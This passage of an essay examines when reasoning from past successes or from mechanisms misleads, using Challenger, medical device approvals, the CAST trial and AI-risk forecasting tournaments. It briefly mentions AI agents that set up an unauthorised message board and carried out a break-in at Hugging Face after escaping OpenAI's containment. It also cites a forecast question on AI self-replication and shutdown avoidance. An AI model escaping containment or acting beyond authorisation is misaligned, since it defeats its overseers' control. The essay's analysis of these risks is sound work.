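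The four cold launches also came after technicians had raised the test pressure, which could explain part of the difference. But even among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only 2 of the 11 warm ones did. If temperature had made no difference, the probability of a split that extreme would have been about 1%. Thiokol had also tested the mechanism by squeezing the rubber and then pulling the metal away. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F hadn't recovered after ten minutes. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. According to the Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the officials who made the final decision didn't know about that written advice or the recent trouble with the joints.

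### Normalization of deviance at NASA and at AI companies

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decision for a 1996 book and called what she found the *normalization of deviance*. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they see the practice as normal. In her account, the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe, because their organisation had kept giving them reasons to believe so.

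Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this idea to the leading AI developers. They draw four causes from research on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and they look for each cause in AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Companies race one another, and the United States races China. People who urge caution then have to prove that a release is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe.
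- **False assurance from past success.** A company releases a model, nothing terrible happens, and it takes this as support for both the model and the tests that approved it. Stricter standards for the next model become harder to argue for.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety staff, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach anyone who can act on it.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Companies write, run and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

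OpenAI did not act on an early sighting of its agents' unauthorised message board. This fits the description of structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding information.

The argument has limits, most of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators do after disasters, so the cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. An organisation that relaxes a rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. The signs they find in AI companies, such as revised safety policies and the resignations of safety researchers, could reflect normalization or companies adapting in difficult conditions. AI companies also discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

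One partial test is whether a company's rules change when new safety evidence arrives, which suggests learning, or loosen when competitors gain ground, which suggests normalization of deviance. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the break-in looks like learning. Anthropic's February 2026 withdrawal of its promise to pause training looks more like normalization, if competition was the reason. Two examples can't settle the question, but anyone can collect more because companies publish their policies and revisions.

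### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which turns an inference from past cases into a rule. Pai (2021) explains in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that a maker must show its device is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device can then serve as the predicate for the next. After many such steps, it can be hard to tell what the original safety claim was based on.

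*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a chain of clearances, each based on similarity to an earlier device, has let regulators clear heavily altered devices, and even novel ones, as equivalent to old ones. There can also be little evidence for the devices at the start of the chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes, each with more than 100 descendants, and found no published clinical data for any of the 11 in the regulator's files.

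The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip from Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, is the best-known failure. The US regulator cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial, based on its similarity to earlier devices. Researchers later traced that chain of similarity back through 95 devices and more than fifty years. Some were older metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. As the ASR's metal ball moved in its metal cup, the joint shed particles that damaged surrounding tissue. Australia's joint replacement register reported from 2007 that ASR hips needed replacing unusually often, but DePuy didn't recall them worldwide until August 2010. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000, and roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

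*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (JAMA, 2023) examined devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices cleared on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices whose predicates had not been recalled (plausible range 3.6 to 11.4).

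People usually cite this result to criticize 510(k), but it also shows that resemblance is informative, since devices that resemble a faulty one often share its faults. The rule is flawed because it lets a maker cite the predicate's approval and ignore its recall.

The overall danger is smaller than these figures suggest. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices, or 0.3%. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices approved through the stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall that cleared devices had. Regulators send the most dangerous devices down the stricter route, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method of approval works better.

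Boeing used a similar argument for the 737 MAX. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety in the new airliner. In the MAX, the flight software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

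Counting failed in these cases because people ignored causes. In the 1980s, doctors made the opposite mistake with drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. Flecainide and encainide suppressed these beats effectively, so they should have saved lives.

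The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out whether they did. Its doctors gave the drugs a favourable start. They first tried the drugs on each patient and then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, about 75% of the group. Of these, 1,498 received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. The doctors stopped this part of the trial in 1989 after following patients for ten months on average. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths, and the trial's records divide them by cause:

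| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They suppressed the extra beats as expected, an effect doctors could observe. But they can also trigger dangerous rhythms, especially in damaged hearts, and this second effect outweighed the first. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease.

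Philosophers of medicine often cite CAST to show that doctors should trust trials over mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that the philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees. He argues that drug companies' money had distorted the evidence, so the case doesn't show that statistics are better evidence than mechanisms in general. A biased account of a mechanism doesn't make reasoning from mechanisms a bad method. Still, researchers discovered the harm by comparing deaths, not by thinking harder about the heart.

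*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then also overextended CAST's result by applying it to people with many other heart conditions, whom the trial had not tested. If so, they may have withheld a useful drug from some patients by applying a count beyond the group it came from.

### The chain reaction that couldn't happen

In May 1940 an article in Scientific American assured readers that uranium experiments would not blow up New York. The essay *Don't Worry* explains the article's reasoning. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. French physicists had tested this with a large mass of uranium under water, and the reaction died out because most of the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms.

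Arithmetic shows why this was weak evidence. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, a single split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, including the first. That makes 2 splits when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. The French result showed that k was below 1 in one arrangement, but a modest change to that arrangement could raise k above 1.

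The physicists who ran the experiment had warned that the result might hold only for their conditions. The article mentioned this and added that most scientists thought the result was very likely true in general. But in March 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had secretly calculated that a small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced a self-sustaining reaction by slowing the neutrons with graphite.

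According to *Don't Worry*, extending the French result would have been justified if nobody could change the relevant conditions, if the result extrapolated smoothly, or if what had been shown to be impossible was what mattered for the risk. The essay compares the article with the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm. That claim may be true of a given system, but AI developers are working hard to reduce that unreliability.

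### Recombinant DNA

Experts have also reasoned from a mechanism to a danger that didn't appear. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria could escape, settle in people and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the experiments could resume under safety rules.

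For engineered bacteria to cause the feared harm, every step in a chain of events had to happen. Each step was possible, but if there are five steps and each has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Nobody had measured how likely the steps were, and when researchers did, several proved unlikely. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lived in culture since 1922, and volunteers who swallowed it carried it for only a few days. In the late 1970s American researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the mice hardly ever became infected. Governments relaxed the rules, and in 1982 diabetics in the United States began to use human insulin made by bacteria.

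The rules may have prevented some accidents, but the harm also failed to appear after governments relaxed them, which counts against the original fear. The pause was still reasonable, because it delayed some experiments by a few months when nobody knew whether the harm would occur. The fear also had some basis for certain uses of the technique. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a virus of mice, enabled it to kill normally resistant mice and some vaccinated ones.

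### Warning signs

Four signs recur in these cases, and people could have seen each of them before the outcome.

| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| An important quantity lies outside the range people have tried | Deck weight and width at Tacoma, temperature at *Challenger*'s launch |
| People count near misses as successes | Swaying bridges, eroded O-rings |
| Small steps add up to a large change | Rising limits on erosion, chains of predicates |
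| People know only part of the mechanism | CAST, the 1940 article, recombinant DNA |

Using the first sign requires knowing which quantities matter, and that can't be learned from a count alone. Engineers can compare a new design with old ones on both the quantities that describe its performance and every quantity that might limit a danger. The *Challenger* case also shows why it helps to plot the uneventful cases alongside the bad ones.

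A near miss can support a claim of safety if a safeguard stopped it as designed and with room to spare. Gas reaching an O-ring does not meet this standard, because the design was meant to keep gas away from it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that Hugging Face's defences work, since they caught the intruders. It is also evidence against OpenAI's precautions, which failed to contain them.

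Small changes can add up unnoticed because each one is easy to defend. If makers enlarge part of a device by 5% at each of 20 clearances, that part ends up 2.7 times its original size, though no version differed much from the earlier device it was compared with. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline exposes this drift, in devices and in successive AI models. It also helps to check whether the standard itself has changed. If managers have raised a limit after every breach, staying within it is little evidence of safety.

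To judge an inference from a mechanism, it helps to know which steps people have measured in the case at hand and whether they have measured the final result. CAST's doctors could see extra heartbeats disappear within days, but they had to count deaths to learn whether the treatment worked. Knowing only part of a mechanism can mislead people in either direction, since it reassured them about heart drugs and alarmed them about *E. coli*.

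None of these signs proves that a failure is coming. Suppose that 5% of bold extensions of a proven design end badly, and that a sign appears before 90% of the failures but also before 30% of the successes. Seeing the sign should then raise the estimated probability of failure from 5% to about 14%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones, because investigators study collapses much more closely than bridges that swayed but stayed up. If a failure could be repaired, a 14% risk would make further tests worth doing, but stopping the project would usually be an overreaction. That risk is far too high to go ahead if the failure would be a catastrophe.

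## How the two methods have done in forecasting AI

Engineers and doctors usually learned of their mistakes within a few years, while people who forecast the effects of advanced AI may have to wait decades. But the forecasters' methods have a track record in other fields, and some of their short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the two ways of forecasting in their 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* uses the base rate from similar cases, while one who takes the *inside view* builds a model of the case at hand, with its plan and likely obstacles.

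Their example is a team that Kahneman joined in Israel in 1976 to write a school curriculum on decision-making. The members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then remembered that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic guess. The team finished eight years later.

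The outside view is enumerative induction that also gives a frequency. The inside view matches mechanism-based induction only loosely, because it relies on people's plans rather than on causes already at work.

### Where base rates beat plans

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, provided the best-known evidence for the outside view. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planners had forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

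Flyvbjerg's remedy for optimistic estimates is to raise them by the overruns of similar past projects. In 2004 this method raised the estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh from £320 million to £400 million, which was supposed to have an 80% chance of being enough. The line opened in 2014, on a partly different route, and cost £776 million, so the adjustment was in the right direction but too small. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods and found that forecasts from past projects were more accurate than the usual planning methods on both cost and time.

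These results are strong evidence against trusting planners who want their project approved, but weaker evidence about AI. Flyvbjerg studied hundreds of similar projects, many of which had gone badly, while few past technologies could have caused a catastrophe.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about advanced AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson took the outside view. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth had therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 65-fold. A third speedup of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

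Hanson's outside view thus predicted major change, but it was reassuring in one respect. He doubted that a single AI project would take over the world, because the earlier jumps had spread their gains across many people, and the industrial jump had spread them more widely than the farming one.

Yudkowsky replied that base rates work for new cases that resemble the old ones, and that AI was not such a case. Human brains had stayed much the same throughout Hanson's data, but an AI system that could improve its own design would be changing the system that made the improvements, and each gain could make the next one easier. He thought one project might therefore pull far ahead of the rest within weeks or even hours. He claimed only a "weak" inside view, which identifies causes and predicts roughly what they will do but not when.

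Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was applying new concepts to distant cases before anyone had tested them on familiar ones. Yudkowsky could answer that Hanson was generalising from only two jumps, which don't show what causes the next one.

Events since then have favoured Hanson on one point, since several rival companies have AI systems of similar ability and none has pulled far ahead. But Hanson expected software copies of human brains to set off the next jump, and nobody has made one. Yudkowsky expected progress to come mostly from a few deep insights, but much of it came from training similar designs on more data with more computing power. The feedback he described, in which AI speeds up AI research, has only recently begun to appear, so the main disagreement remains open.

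### The tournament

Few of the claims made in 2008 were precise enough to score. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's post on the biological questions, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They forecast alone, then worked in teams that debated the questions and wrote up their reasons. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the institute paid participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting each other's forecasts.

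*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the tournament's final median forecasts for AI. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| By 2100, because of AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

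Months of debate hardly changed these views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) says that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, which should have led the two groups to converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, and that the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

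Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This counts somewhat against their forecasts, though nobody would soon prove the superforecasters wrong either.

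The samples also limit how far the medians generalize. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Question wording can change the answers too. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experienced forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody ran the same test on them.

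Superforecasters adjusted base rates rather than simply applying them. For a natural pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, teams most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to help. They also disagreed about which centuries to count, a common problem in choosing a reference class.

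On AI, the superforecasters seem to have distrusted a detailed model. Ajeya Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the economy. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that when the institute put the superforecasters' own forecasts of prices, spending and efficiency into the model, it gave about a 35% chance of such an AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to doubt the model, or they may not have noticed what their other forecasts implied.

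### Committed sceptics and worried experts

Some readers thought the tournament failed to produce agreement because the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31 hours. Each side could summarise the other's case well.

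The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, not the debate. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so neither median is typical of a wider group.

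The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. They said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The worried experts gave more weight to theory. They started from the observation that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

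The worried experts also had a reference class, and the sceptics also reasoned about causes, for instance that killing people in remote places would be hard. Comparing the two groups is therefore not a clean test of the two views.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried experts' case left out its opening claim, that survival requires many things to go right. This claim greatly changes the estimated risk. A catastrophe that needs five steps, like the feared spread of engineered bacteria, has only about a 3% chance even if each step is 50% likely. If survival needs five things, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A general distrust of long arguments is not enough to determine which description fits AI.

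The study also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would shift people's estimates. The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median worried expert gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 22.7-point gap between a typical worried expert and a typical sceptic. The break-in at Hugging Face showed some related abilities, but there was no failed attempt to shut those agents down.

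### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve. Three of the questions concerned standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

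| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

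Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so neither was too cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median forecast of the whole group was more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

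The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In the panel's 2026 results, both groups again underestimated some AI progress, and the institute said recent test scores suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating it. In June 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in 2022.

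### From capability to catastrophe

These results are a good reason to listen to the AI experts about capability. If the four results in the table were independent, the product of their ratios would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The same general progress drove all four, so the true figure is much lower, but it still favours the experts.

Much less of this applies to forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2024 study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%, but their probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

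In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so disagreement about AI progress explains only part of the gap.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also almost no evidence about which group is right. If a 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026 would still be about 99%. With a 0.12% risk, it would be almost 100%. The people who expect the higher risk also think most of it lies ahead, which makes the years without a catastrophe even less informative.

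A forecaster's own record doesn't settle whom to believe either. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that closed within two years. Trusting their forecasts for 2100 on that basis is itself an induction from a record to different conditions. The same applies to trusting AI experts because they were right about mathematics tests. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

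*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether AI risk should be expressed as a single probability. It gives the example of a die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that our ignorance about AI is of this kind, so a range can be more honest than a single number. But a range is less convenient for making decisions, and people would still disagree about where its ends belong.

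The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group that proves right about the state of AI in 2030 should be trusted about the risk by 2100.
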